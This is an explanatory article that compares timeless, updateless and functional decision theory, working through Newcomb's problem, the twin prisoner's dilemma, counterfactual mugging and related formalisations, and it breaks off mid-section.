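# How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory differ

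## What are the three theories, and what do they share?

Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are closely related theories of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed TDT. Wei Dai, a programmer who wrote regularly on the web forum LessWrong, proposed UDT. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later proposed FDT. All three wanted an alternative to causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, the two theories that most philosophers had been divided between since the 1970s. Followers of either older theory do badly in at least one well-known problem.

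Nearly all decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. To find an action's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a $20 ticket has a 30% chance of paying $100. If she buys it, she gains $80 with probability 0.3 and loses $20 with probability 0.7. The expected gain is $24 − $14 = $10, so she buys it. This calculation assumes that every dollar is worth the same to her. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes that assumption in all its examples, and so do the thought experiments below.

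Decision theories differ in how they calculate the probabilities. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online reference article, the central question of the field is how an agent should condition her probabilities on a decision she is still considering. The answer hardly matters for the lottery ticket, because her purchase has no connection with the draw, but it matters a great deal in other problems.

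### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these problems, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right in 99% of such cases has already forecast her choice. It put the million in box B if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. Nothing will now change the contents.

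| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. Learning that the agent took only box B makes it 99% likely that the box is full, for an expected $990,000. Learning that the agent took both boxes makes it 99% likely that box B is empty, for an expected $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only box B.

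Causal decision theorists count only what the action would cause. The box is already full or empty, and however likely the agent thinks it is to be full, taking box A as well adds exactly $1,000, so the causal agent takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the other box empty, so she gets only the $1,000.

Evidential decision theory passes the test of Newcomb's problem, but its critics point to the smoking lesion, a problem due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An evidential agent who would enjoy smoking refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining cannot remove it. A causal agent smokes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that, to be consistent, a rational agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box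 and refrain.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) denied that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem share a structure. If a causal agent is offered, well in advance, an irrevocable resolution to take only box B, she accepts, because the resolution will cause the predictor to fill the box. If she is offered an irrevocable resolution never to smoke, which is harmless in this problem, she declines, because the resolution cannot change whether she has the lesion. (Yudkowsky's version uses chewing gum and a gene instead of smoking and a lesion.) So even by the causal theorist's standards, the predictor and the lesion differ in a way that matters to the decision, and the three newer theories are attempts to build that difference into the rule of choice.

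### Settling the output of a procedure

In all three theories, an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her own decision procedure, wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gave the slogan "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The computation is abstract in the way a sum is, and the agent's brain may be one of several physical systems that carry it out.

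His example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer who knows the exact physical state of each machine but has not done the multiplication is unsure what either will display. When she learns that the Martian one shows 56,088, she concludes that the Venusian one does too, before any signal could pass between the planets. She had been unsure of the product, which determines both displays. In this report, two events have a logical dependence when both depend on the output of the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence".

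Logical dependence is narrower than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting the Paris one a different colour would not change the one in Tokyo. The smoking lesion is likewise correlated with the agent's decision but does not compute it, so Yudkowsky and Soares hold the lesion's probability fixed when they compare smoking with abstaining, and their agent smokes. Logical dependence is also wider than causation, which they treat as a special case of it. For example, if the Paris calculator had given a different answer, a clerk copying it down would have written something different.

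The predictor in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, must use some representation of the agent to be right 99% of the time. This could be a simulation, a mental model or a page of notes, but it has to reproduce what her procedure will do. So when she supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she supposes both that she takes only box B and that the predictor very probably expected this. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. When she supposes the output "two boxes", it is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. The evidential agent gets the same figures by different reasoning, which is why the two agents agree here but disagree about the lesion.

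These payoffs favour one-boxing if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, assuming it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached the same answer through programming. Suppose the agent is an AI with source code S. It receives an input string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is also a program, which runs S on X at various points. The AI should look for all those points and return whichever Y gives the best outcome for the whole program. One such point is where a predictor runs S on X to decide whether to fill a box. The AI should also count any point where a predictor runs a different program that logically must give the same output.

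The prisoner's dilemma shows the idea without any predictor. Two people in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent's opponent is her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | each gets $1,000,000 | agent gets $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent gets $1,001,000, twin $0 | each gets $1,000 |

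A causal agent defects because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin defects for the same reason, and each leaves with $1,000. Followers of TDT, UDT and FDT observe that if the twin is an exact copy with the same information, both run the same computation and must make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, so they cooperate. The agent's four possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are essentially the same problem, with the other prisoner in the predictor's place.

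A follower of any of the three theories still defects against an opponent who will defect regardless. The hard cases are opponents who think somewhat, but not exactly, like the agent. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that the gaps in his theory included its handling of computations that correlate only uncertainly with the agent's own, and of computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly.

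The standard complaint against one-boxing is that the predictor simply rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem could be rigged this way. For example, a predictor might reward only people who, on principle, choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and their riches would not show that the principle is sound. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will decide, not how she decides it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This answers the charge that the problem favours a particular theory, but not the causal theorist's main point. She can grant that one-boxers are richer and still maintain that, once the boxes are sealed, taking box A as well gains money and loses nothing.

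The shared idea raises a second difficulty. If the agent's procedure is deterministic, it has just one output for a given input, and supposing another is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky concedes that a timeless agent imagines several worlds while deciding and that all but one are logically impossible, but he defends this on the grounds that she does not yet know which one is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory. They add that people seem to reason this way tolerably well whenever they notice that someone is predicting them, which is some reason for hope but doesn't explain how the reasoning works.

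### Observation, action and policy

Describing where the theories disagree requires three terms. An observation is what the agent has seen or remembers when she must choose. An action is what she then does. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might have.

Suppose a cyclist reaches a crossing where the light is green or red, and can ride on or stop. Two observations and two actions give four policies.

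| Policy | If the light is green | If the light is red |
|---|---|---|
| Always ride | ride | ride |
| Obey the light | ride | stop |
| Reverse the light | stop | ride |
| Always stop | stop | stop |

The number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations, so it grows fast. Three actions and ten observations give 59,049 policies. Every policy also specifies an action for the observation that the cyclist turns out not to make. If the light is green, what she would have done at a red one ordinarily doesn't matter, and she can find the best policy by working out the best action for each colour separately. But if a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what she would do at a red light, that part of her policy affects what happens to her at a green one.

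In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same closed box whatever the predictor did, so her observation gives her no information about its contents. Because there is only one possible observation, choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an action. The same is true of exact copies who have the same information. The theories therefore agree in both problems despite their different rules, and other problems are needed to tell them apart.

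### How the theories appeared

Yudkowsky was discussing TDT on LessWrong before he explained it there. The forum's page on *Timeless Decision Theory* lists his post of 20 July 2009 about problems he could not solve with it. On 13 August, Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish the theory soon, and offered a synthesis of the forum's ideas and his own. This post introduced UDT, although the name came later. Dai then asked Yudkowsky why he had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about uncertainty over the results of computations. Yudkowsky replied on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting points from which a reader with the right background could reconstruct the theory.

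In 2010 Dai revised his proposal in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The 2009 theory is now called UDT 1.0, and the revision is called UDT 1.1. Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, which dates the post to 18 February, describes the change as a move from comparing actions to comparing policies. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT came out the same year.

Seven years later, on 13 October 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares released the FDT paper as a preprint. By then, Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein had written "Cheating Death in Damascus", a shorter case for FDT addressed to academic philosophers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that paper in March 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020.

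The theories in these works differ on three points. First, TDT is updateful, meaning that its agent updates her probabilities on her observation before comparing options, while agents who follow UDT or the main published formula of FDT compare options using their prior probabilities. Second, TDT, UDT 1.0 and that FDT formula are act-based, meaning that the agent compares actions only for her present observation, while a UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and then does what the best one prescribes for her observation. Third, to work out what depends on the choice, TDT and FDT agents use a diagram like statisticians' causal diagrams, with added entries for the results of computations, whereas Dai left this task to an unspecified faculty that he called "mathematical intuition".

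## What does each theory compare, and with what information?

The three differences are easiest to see in a shared notation. S is the agent's decision procedure and x is her observation, so S(x) is the procedure's output given x. The letter a stands for an action, o for an outcome, and U(o) for that outcome's utility. A policy π assigns the action π(x) to observation x. P is the agent's prior, the probabilities she holds before she observes anything.

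The arrow □→ means "would lead to", so P(S(x) = a □→ o) is the probability that outcome o would come about if her procedure returned a on observation x. A vertical bar means "given", and she takes whatever follows it as known. Σ is the sum over all outcomes, and "argmax over a" is the action that makes that sum largest.

```
TDT:      S(x) = argmax over a of  Σ U(o) · P( S(x) = a □→ o | x )
UDT 1.0:  S(x) = argmax over a of  Σ U(o) · P( S(x) = a □→ o )
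FDT:      S(x) = argmax over a of  Σ U(o) · P( S(x) = a □→ o )
UDT 1.1:  S(x) = π*(x),  where
          π* = argmax over π of    Σ U(o) · P( S = π □→ o )
```

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives nearly the same formula for TDT, with "rest of universe" in place of x after the vertical bar. The agent's observation is part of what she knows about the rest of the universe, so x is a fair abbreviation.

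The LessWrong wiki's article *updateless decision theory* starts from a formula that conditions on the agent's action and observations, and gets UDT 1.0 by dropping the observations. The agent still uses her observation x, since she is deciding what her procedure should return on x rather than on some other input, but she does not use it as evidence about which world she is in.

The FDT line simplifies the main equation of Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operation in place of the arrow. The agent has a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. To apply "do", she sets one entry in the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. A causal agent does this to the entry for her physical act, while an FDT agent does it to the entry for her procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred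 an operator that takes any logical sentence and describes the world as it would be if that sentence were true. They could not define one, so they require the graph as an input. The model that an FDT agent gives to FDT includes an entry for FDT's own output. This isn't circular, because she needs only a name for that output to build the model, not its value.

In the UDT 1.1 lines, π* is the best policy and π*(x) is the action it assigns to x. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls the choice among whole policies "policy selection". It treats this as separate from the logical reading of the arrow, because an agent could choose among policies and still count only what her choice physically causes.

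### The formulas at a crossing

The formulas can be applied to the cyclist at the traffic light. Suppose the light is green 60% of the time and red 40%. Riding on is worth 10 to her at a green light and −50 at a red one, and stopping is worth 0. She sees green.

If she follows TDT, she takes the green light as known and compares 10 for riding with 0 for stopping.

If she follows UDT 1.0, she asks what her procedure should return on green, and weights each answer's payoff by the 60% chance of a green light. Riding is worth 0.6 × 10 + r = 6 + r and stopping is worth 0.6 × 0 + r = r, where r is the contribution from red lights. Her answer for green does not change r, so she rides.

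If she follows UDT 1.1, she scores all four policies. Always riding is worth 6 − 20 = −14, obeying the light 6, reversing it −20, and always stopping 0. She picks "obey the light", looks up its action for green, and rides.

All three calculations lead to the same action because r is the same whichever answer she gives for green. If a predictor had changed the lights after forecasting what she does at a green one, r would depend on that answer too, and the updateful and updateless calculations could lead to different actions.

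### Reading a theory's type off its formula

Three features of a decision theory's formula determine what type of theory it is. The variable under the argmax shows whether the agent chooses among actions or policies. The terms to the right of the conditioning bar show whether she conditions on her observation. The third feature is how she interprets "if I chose this". She may treat her choice as evidence, as a cause, or as the output of her decision procedure.

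| Theory | Options compared | Conditions on the observation? | "If I chose this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | actions | yes | as news |
| Causal decision theory | actions | yes | causal |
| TDT | actions | yes | logical |
| UDT 1.0 | actions | no | logical |
| FDT, main formula | actions | no | logical |
| UDT 1.1 | policies | no | logical |

Dai moved from comparing actions to comparing policies because UDT 1.0 agents sometimes fail to coordinate. FDT's main formula compares the same things as UDT 1.0 and uses the same information. But Dai disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how to work out what depends on a choice, and the word "logical" obscures this disagreement.

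Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they too prefer a version in which the agent compares policies. They say the choice between versions matters in certain problems with several agents, but in none of the problems in their paper. "FDT" can therefore refer to either of two rows in this table, so a comparison of "FDT" with "UDT" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the versions.

### Dai's set-up as McAllister formalised it

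Dai did not write his theory in terms of outcomes and arrows. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent cares about how a list of programs will run, each of which may describe a world she lives in. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note that leaves out nearly all the motivation, turned this into a list of things that anyone who builds such an agent must specify:

- a sequence of programs P1, P2 and so on;
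- a set of inputs the agent might receive, and a set of outputs she might return;
- for each program, the execution histories it might produce, as far as she or her designer knows (an execution history is a complete record of one run);
- a utility function U over combinations of histories, with one history for each program;
- a function M, Dai's "mathematical intuition".

M takes an input X, an output Y and a combination of histories E, and gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on X. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of returning Y on X is the sum, over every E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E). The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility.

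Newcomb's problem can be written as one short program. The program first runs the agent's procedure, or something that predicts it, to determine whether box B is filled. It then runs the procedure itself to determine which boxes the agent takes. The program has four possible histories.

| Execution history | Utility | M if she returns "one box" | M if she returns "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B full, she takes only B | $1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0 |
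| Box B empty, she takes only B | $0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Box B full, she takes both | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Box B empty, she takes both | $1,000 | 0 | 0.99 |

Multiplying and adding gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same figures as before. The only hard part is filling in the two columns for M, and neither McAllister nor Dai gives a method for this. McAllister believes that Dai usually imagined M as having full access to the programs' source code, but the formalism requires only that the agent know enough to assign the probabilities.

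A UDT 1.0 agent does not condition on X, even though X appears in M(X, Y, E). M returns the probability of E if the procedure were to return Y on X. That supposition concerns one entry in the procedure's table of responses and doesn't assume that the procedure ever receives X. A world program that never gives it X therefore keeps its full weight in the sum.

Dai pointed out that this makes explicit Bayesian updating unnecessary. When the agent receives X, she may work out that some of the programs never run her on X and don't depend on what she would return for X. Those programs contribute the same amount to every option, as the red lights did for the cyclist, so she can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest.

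According to Dai, if the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, she can express them as a probability for each program and a utility function for each program's histories. In McAllister's formula, the prior over worlds, made up of these probabilities, is part of U, so an agent who thinks one world twice as likely as another gives events in it twice the weight. M covers only her uncertainty about how the programs would run if she chose a given output.

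For UDT 1.1, McAllister adds a set of input-output mappings that the agent might be carrying out, as far as she knows, and M takes a whole mapping f in place of the pair X and Y. Before using any input, the agent computes the expected utility of each mapping and finds the best one. When X arrives, she returns the output that mapping assigns to X. If she remembers the best mapping, she scores every mapping only once, whereas a UDT 1.0 agent scores just the available actions but does so after each observation.

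### Does UDT 1.1 return an action or a policy?

Writers on UDT have disagreed about what the UDT 1.1 formula returns. A common version has UDT(x) on the left and an argmax over policies on the right. The left side looks like an action, because a decision procedure takes an observation and returns something to do. The right side is a policy, so the equation, taken literally, sets a single action equal to a table of actions.

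One repair is to read UDT(x) as the policy the agent would adopt after seeing x. Her action is then that policy applied to x, or UDT(x)(x). This reading makes sense if the agent uses x to search for the best policy. But in UDT 1.1 she conditions on nothing, so she would find the same policy whatever she had seen. A simpler repair is to let UDT stand for the best policy, so that UDT(x) is the action that policy assigns to x.

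McAllister's version takes the simpler approach of returning an action, after finding the mapping in a separate step. Soares and Fallenstein describe a search that returns a policy, and add in a footnote that the best action is the one this policy assigns to the agent's observation. The agent behaves the same under either notation. But UDT(x)(x) would correctly describe an agent that updates on x and then chooses among policies, so readers may wrongly conclude from it that UDT 1.1 is updateful.

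### Six theories on two axes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) arranges evidential, causal and functional decision theory on a grid. Its graphs have one node for each event and another for the mechanism that determines how the event responds to its inputs. Here, Act is the node for what the agent does, and Rule is the node for her policy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's method of forecasting depends on Rule.

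One difference between the theories is how the agent calculates expected utility. An evidential agent conditions on her choice. A causal agent uses the "do" operation to intervene in a graph of physical causes. A functional agent intervenes in a graph that also includes logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues explain the difference between the two graphs with twins who run the same source code. If changing an agent's policy means changing how the code compiled on her own machine, her twin's policy stays the same, but if it means changing how that code compiles everywhere, her twin's policy changes too.

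On the other axis, an updateful agent chooses Act and conditions on what she has seen, while an updateless agent chooses Rule and conditions on nothing. Two rows and three columns give six theories, and MacDermott and colleagues worked out what each recommends in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, and the transparent Newcomb problem. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills box B only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full.

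| Theory | Expected utility of | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | Act, given the observation | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | do(Act), given the observation, physical graph | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | do(Act), given the observation, logical graph | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
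| Updateless evidential | Rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | do(Rule), physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless functional (FDT) | do(Rule), logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

The updateless causal agent in the fifth row takes one box, although causal decision theorists are known for taking both. She asks which policy it would be best to have, and her policy physically influences the predictor's forecast. She defects against her twin because she treats the twin's copy of the program as a separate physical thing. This is why, in the grid, FDT agents take one box in the transparent problem because they are updateless, not because of their view of logical dependence.

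The three problems don't separate all six theories. In all three, updateful functional agents act the same way as EDT agents, and FDT agents act the same way as updateless evidential agents. MacDermott and colleagues say the updateful pair disagree about a blackmail problem. They think the updateless pair disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

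Applying each theory also requires different evidence. An evidential agent can watch people like herself face the same problem and record what they saw, did and received. A causal agent needs an experiment that assigns actions to such people at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. An updateless causal agent needs the same experiment, but with policies assigned instead of actions. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues found no experiment that could provide the evidence, even in principle, because nobody has worked out how to observe what would happen if source code compiled differently everywhere.

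### Choosing for an observation and updating on it

The grid has no separate row for agents who choose an action without conditioning on their observation, although UDT 1.0 and FDT's main formula both work this way. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, selects the action that the agent's rule returns on her current observation, not the whole rule. MacDermott and colleagues caution against confusing this with updatefulness, and say that for simplicity they treat FDT as selecting the whole rule.

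Updateless and updateful agents are easy to confuse because both consider only what to do about x. When the cyclist asks "What should my procedure return on green?", she is reasoning updatelessly. Green only labels the entry she is filling in, and red lights keep their 40% weight in her sum. When she asks "Given that the light is green, what should I do?", she is treating green as evidence, so red lights drop out. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same contrast when they write that a CDT agent responds to an observation by conditioning on it, while an FDT agent responds by changing which entry in the graph she intervenes on.

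The FDT paper contains a slip on this point. Its formula for what an FDT agent does on seeing a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem includes the condition that she has observed a full box. But its figure for taking one box, $990,000 plus a small term, includes a 1% chance that the box is empty. If the calculation had conditioned on seeing a full box, the figure would have been exactly $1,000,000. The calculation is therefore updateless, which matches the paper's main equation.

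MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must both choose Rule in place of Act and stop conditioning on her observation. The cyclist example shows why she needs both changes. If the cyclist does not condition on the colour but still compares physical acts, riding whatever the colour is worth −14 and stopping is worth 0, so she stops at a green light. If she compares policies but still conditions on green, "always ride" and "obey the light" both score 10, and the other two policies score 0. What a policy prescribes for red no longer counts, so she is back to comparing riding with stopping. MacDermott and colleagues found it somewhat difficult to think of a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy while conditioning on the observation differs from choosing an action that way.

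A UDT 1.0 agent also avoids the cyclist's mistake at the green light. She compares outputs of her procedure on the input "green", leaving its output on red as it is, rather than comparing physical acts or whole policies. This is a coherent position between the two rows of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues merge it with UDT 1.1, and so lose the distinction that led Dai to revise his theory.

### Was updateful FDT new?

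MacDermott and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no updateful variant of FDT had appeared in the literature, though they note a similarity to work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. TDT is an obvious candidate for such a variant. Like an updateful functional agent, a TDT agent compares actions, conditions on what it has observed, and treats a predictor's forecast or a twin's action as changing with its choice.

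The formulas differ in where the agent intervenes. The TDT agent intervenes on her computation's output, which determines both her act and the predictor's forecast. In the updateful variant she intervenes on Act, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between Rule and Act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. Both formulas express the same idea, since either intervention affects everything that depends on her procedure.

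The idea was in circulation before 2023. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* dates from 2009. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Carlsmith, Beckstead, Demski and colleagues, 2021) records a conversation between staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Abram Demski, a researcher at the institute, remarked there that updateful FDT is basically TDT. MacDermott and colleagues cite that conversation for another purpose. They also cite Dai's forum post, so they did not count only journal articles as literature. Their definition in terms of mechanised graphs and its place in a grid were new, but the theory was not.

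Updateful FDT may still not be simply TDT renamed, because the two may differ when an observation depends on the agent's choice. Pearl distinguishes what would happen if someone intervened from what would have happened had things gone differently, given what did happen. The formula of MacDermott and colleagues has the form of the first. Their agent intervenes, then keeps only the possibilities that fit her actual observation. If she has seen a full box, it stays full whatever she supposes about her choice, so she takes both boxes.

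Yudkowsky's summary of TDT reverses the steps. The agent first conditions on what she knows, then performs surgery on the output of her computation, and Yudkowsky calls the result a counterfactual. In Pearl's scheme, an agent who reasons this way and sees a full box infers background facts from it, such as that the predictor is working properly. She then supposes a different output and recalculates everything downstream, which can include whether the box is full, so she might leave the $1,000 behind.

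That reading would explain why Yudkowsky's post lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once he is in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this problem is equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem, in which updateful FDT agents take both boxes. If TDT is exactly updateful FDT, a TDT agent should refuse to pay. The reading also fits the exchange's terminology notes, according to which TDT fails on counterfactual mugging. That problem depends on a coin toss, and no output of the agent's procedure would have changed how the coin landed.

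Yudkowsky's formula is too informal to settle the order of the steps, because "rest of universe" might or might not include an observation that depends on the agent's choice. If the observation does not depend on that choice, the order makes no difference, and TDT and updateful FDT recommend the same action.

### Garrabrant's third axis

MacDermott and colleagues present their grid as a simplified version of a scheme that Scott Garrabrant, another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed informally in the 2021 exchange. Garrabrant classified theories as evidential or causal, as updateful or updateless, and by whether they take a physical or an algorithmic view of the agent. On the physical view, the agent chooses for herself, here and now, while on the algorithmic view she chooses for all agents like her in situations like this one.

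Three axes with two positions each give eight combinations, but MacDermott and colleagues doubt that all eight are distinct theories. They argue that the third axis makes no difference for an evidential agent, because evidence about what she will decide here and now is also evidence about what agents like her decide, and vice versa. They therefore use the third axis only to separate causal from functional theories, with a physical view of the agent giving CDT and an algorithmic view giving the functional theories. This leaves six combinations, whose names match those already in use.

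Dai's theory doesn't fit easily into this simplification. In another footnote, MacDermott and colleagues say that he intended UDT to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic. On their grid, that would put it in the same cell as updateless evidential decision theory, although the two seem to give different answers to the smoking lesion problem. They prefer to class UDT as functional, because the kind of dependence it is meant to capture appears to be the same as FDT's, but they say the comparison is hard because neither theory has a full formal definition. Garrabrant's axes can place UDT as Dai described it, but they do so by separating algorithmic from non-algorithmic theories, a distinction that should make no difference to an evidential agent if MacDermott and colleagues are right. Neither scheme separates choosing actions from choosing policies, so UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 occupy the same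 position in both.

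## Which problems separate a theory that updates from one that does not?

The cyclist's three calculations agreed at the traffic light because what happened at a red light did not depend on what she would do at a green one. Updateful and updateless agents choose differently when the outcome in one case does depend on what the agent would do in another. In the problems below, a predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to one observation, and the forecast affects her outcome in cases other than the one she sees.

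### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, devised the clearest case. Omega, a predictor that the agent knows is honest, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on tails. She first learns of the game when Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails, explains the rules and asks for the money. Omega will never offer the game again.

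An updateful agent conditions on the coin having landed tails. She now assigns heads probability 0, so the $10,000 no longer contributes to her expected value. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses.

An updateless agent uses the probabilities she would have had before the toss. If Omega never makes mistakes, her comparison looks like this:

| Response to tails | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected payoff |
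|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She pays the $100 even though she knows that the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing in return. The $4,950 is the *ex ante* value of her policy, its expected payoff before she observes anything.

Omega need not be infallible. Suppose it forecasts correctly with probability p, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. If the coin lands heads, a payer then collects with probability p, and a refuser collects by mistake with probability 1 − p.

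```
Pay:     0.5 × p × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100   =  $5,000p − $50
Refuse:  0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000          =  $5,000 − $5,000p
```

Paying is better when $10,000p exceeds $5,050, that is, when p is above 0.505. Omega needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss because the prize is a hundred times the payment. For a prize G and a payment C, the threshold is ½ + C/(2G). If the prize were $200, Omega would have to be right more than 75% of the time, and if it were $100 or less, paying would never be better. At 99% accuracy and the original stakes, paying has an expected value of $4,900 and refusing has one of $50.

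If Omega is better at recognising payers than refusers, or the reverse, paying is the better policy when Omega is more than one percentage point more likely to expect payment from someone who would pay than from someone who would refuse. Omega could mistake 90% of refusers for payers, and as long as it recognised 92% of payers, paying would still be worth $50 more on average. The updateful agent refuses whatever these probabilities are, because she has already ruled out the only case in which Omega pays out.

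### Dai's program for the mugging

*Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a short program for this problem. Dai has Omega ask for the money on heads and pay out on tails, and he starts the agent off with $100. With the coin turned round to match the description above, and the code condensed, his program comes to this:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
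        balance -= 100
    if coin == "heads" and forecast(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance += 10000
    return balance
```

S is the agent's own procedure, and "forecast" is whatever method Omega uses to predict it. The agent wants to maximise her average final balance over the two ways the coin can land. If S returns "pay" on tails, she ends with $0 on tails and, if the forecast is right, $10,100 on heads, which averages $5,050. If S returns anything else, she ends with $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950. If Omega can make mistakes, the agent has to examine the forecasting method and judge how accurate it is. Dai leaves this to the agent's mathematical intuition.

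The program also shows why she can't ignore the heads run after seeing tails. When the coin lands heads, Omega asks her nothing, but it predicts S("tails"), so what she returns on tails still affects that run. If Omega tossed another coin instead of predicting, she could ignore the heads run and keep her $100.

The discussion beneath Dai's post contains another argument for the same answer. If the AI's creator had had time to write a table with the best output for every input the AI might receive, she would have written "pay" in the row for tails, since that entry had the higher expected utility when she was writing the table. The AI can work out what she would have written and do it.

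### Why logical dependence does not help a TDT agent

A TDT agent knows that her output on tails also determines Omega's forecast. But she has conditioned on the coin landing tails, and in that case the forecast doesn't affect anyone's money. A different output wouldn't have changed how the coin landed either. She therefore sees no gain to offset the $100 she would pay.

A TDT agent decides on behalf of every instance of herself that shares the knowledge relevant to the decision and exists in a world her observations still allow. This is enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor models her in her own world, and for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In counterfactual mugging, the instances that would have to cooperate are in mutually exclusive worlds. One knows that the coin landed tails and the other knows that it landed heads, so neither considers the other's world possible.

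An updateless agent avoids this by first setting aside the one bit of information that distinguishes the two instances, the result of the toss. Reasoning from what is left, both instances choose the same joint strategy of paying on tails and collecting on heads. Each then uses her own result to determine her part.

Updateless choice differs slightly from making a promise in advance. A causal agent who could bind herself before the toss would do so, because the promise would cause Omega to expect payment. But to rely on promises, she would have to exist early enough to make them and foresee every situation they had to cover, and in counterfactual mugging she learns of the game too late. The updateless agent needs only the knowledge that the two instances share, even if there was never a time when she knew only that.

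### The transparent Newcomb problem

Unlike the coin flip in counterfactual mugging, what the agent sees in the transparent Newcomb problem depends on her. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, fills box B only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 if she saw box B full.

Suppose she sees that box B is full. If she updates on this, she compares $1,000,000 for taking box B alone with $1,001,000 for taking both, and takes both. She does so whether she is a causal or an evidential agent, because her choice no longer gives her evidence about what box B contains.

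An updateless agent scores the policies instead. She has two possible observations and two possible actions, which gives four policies:

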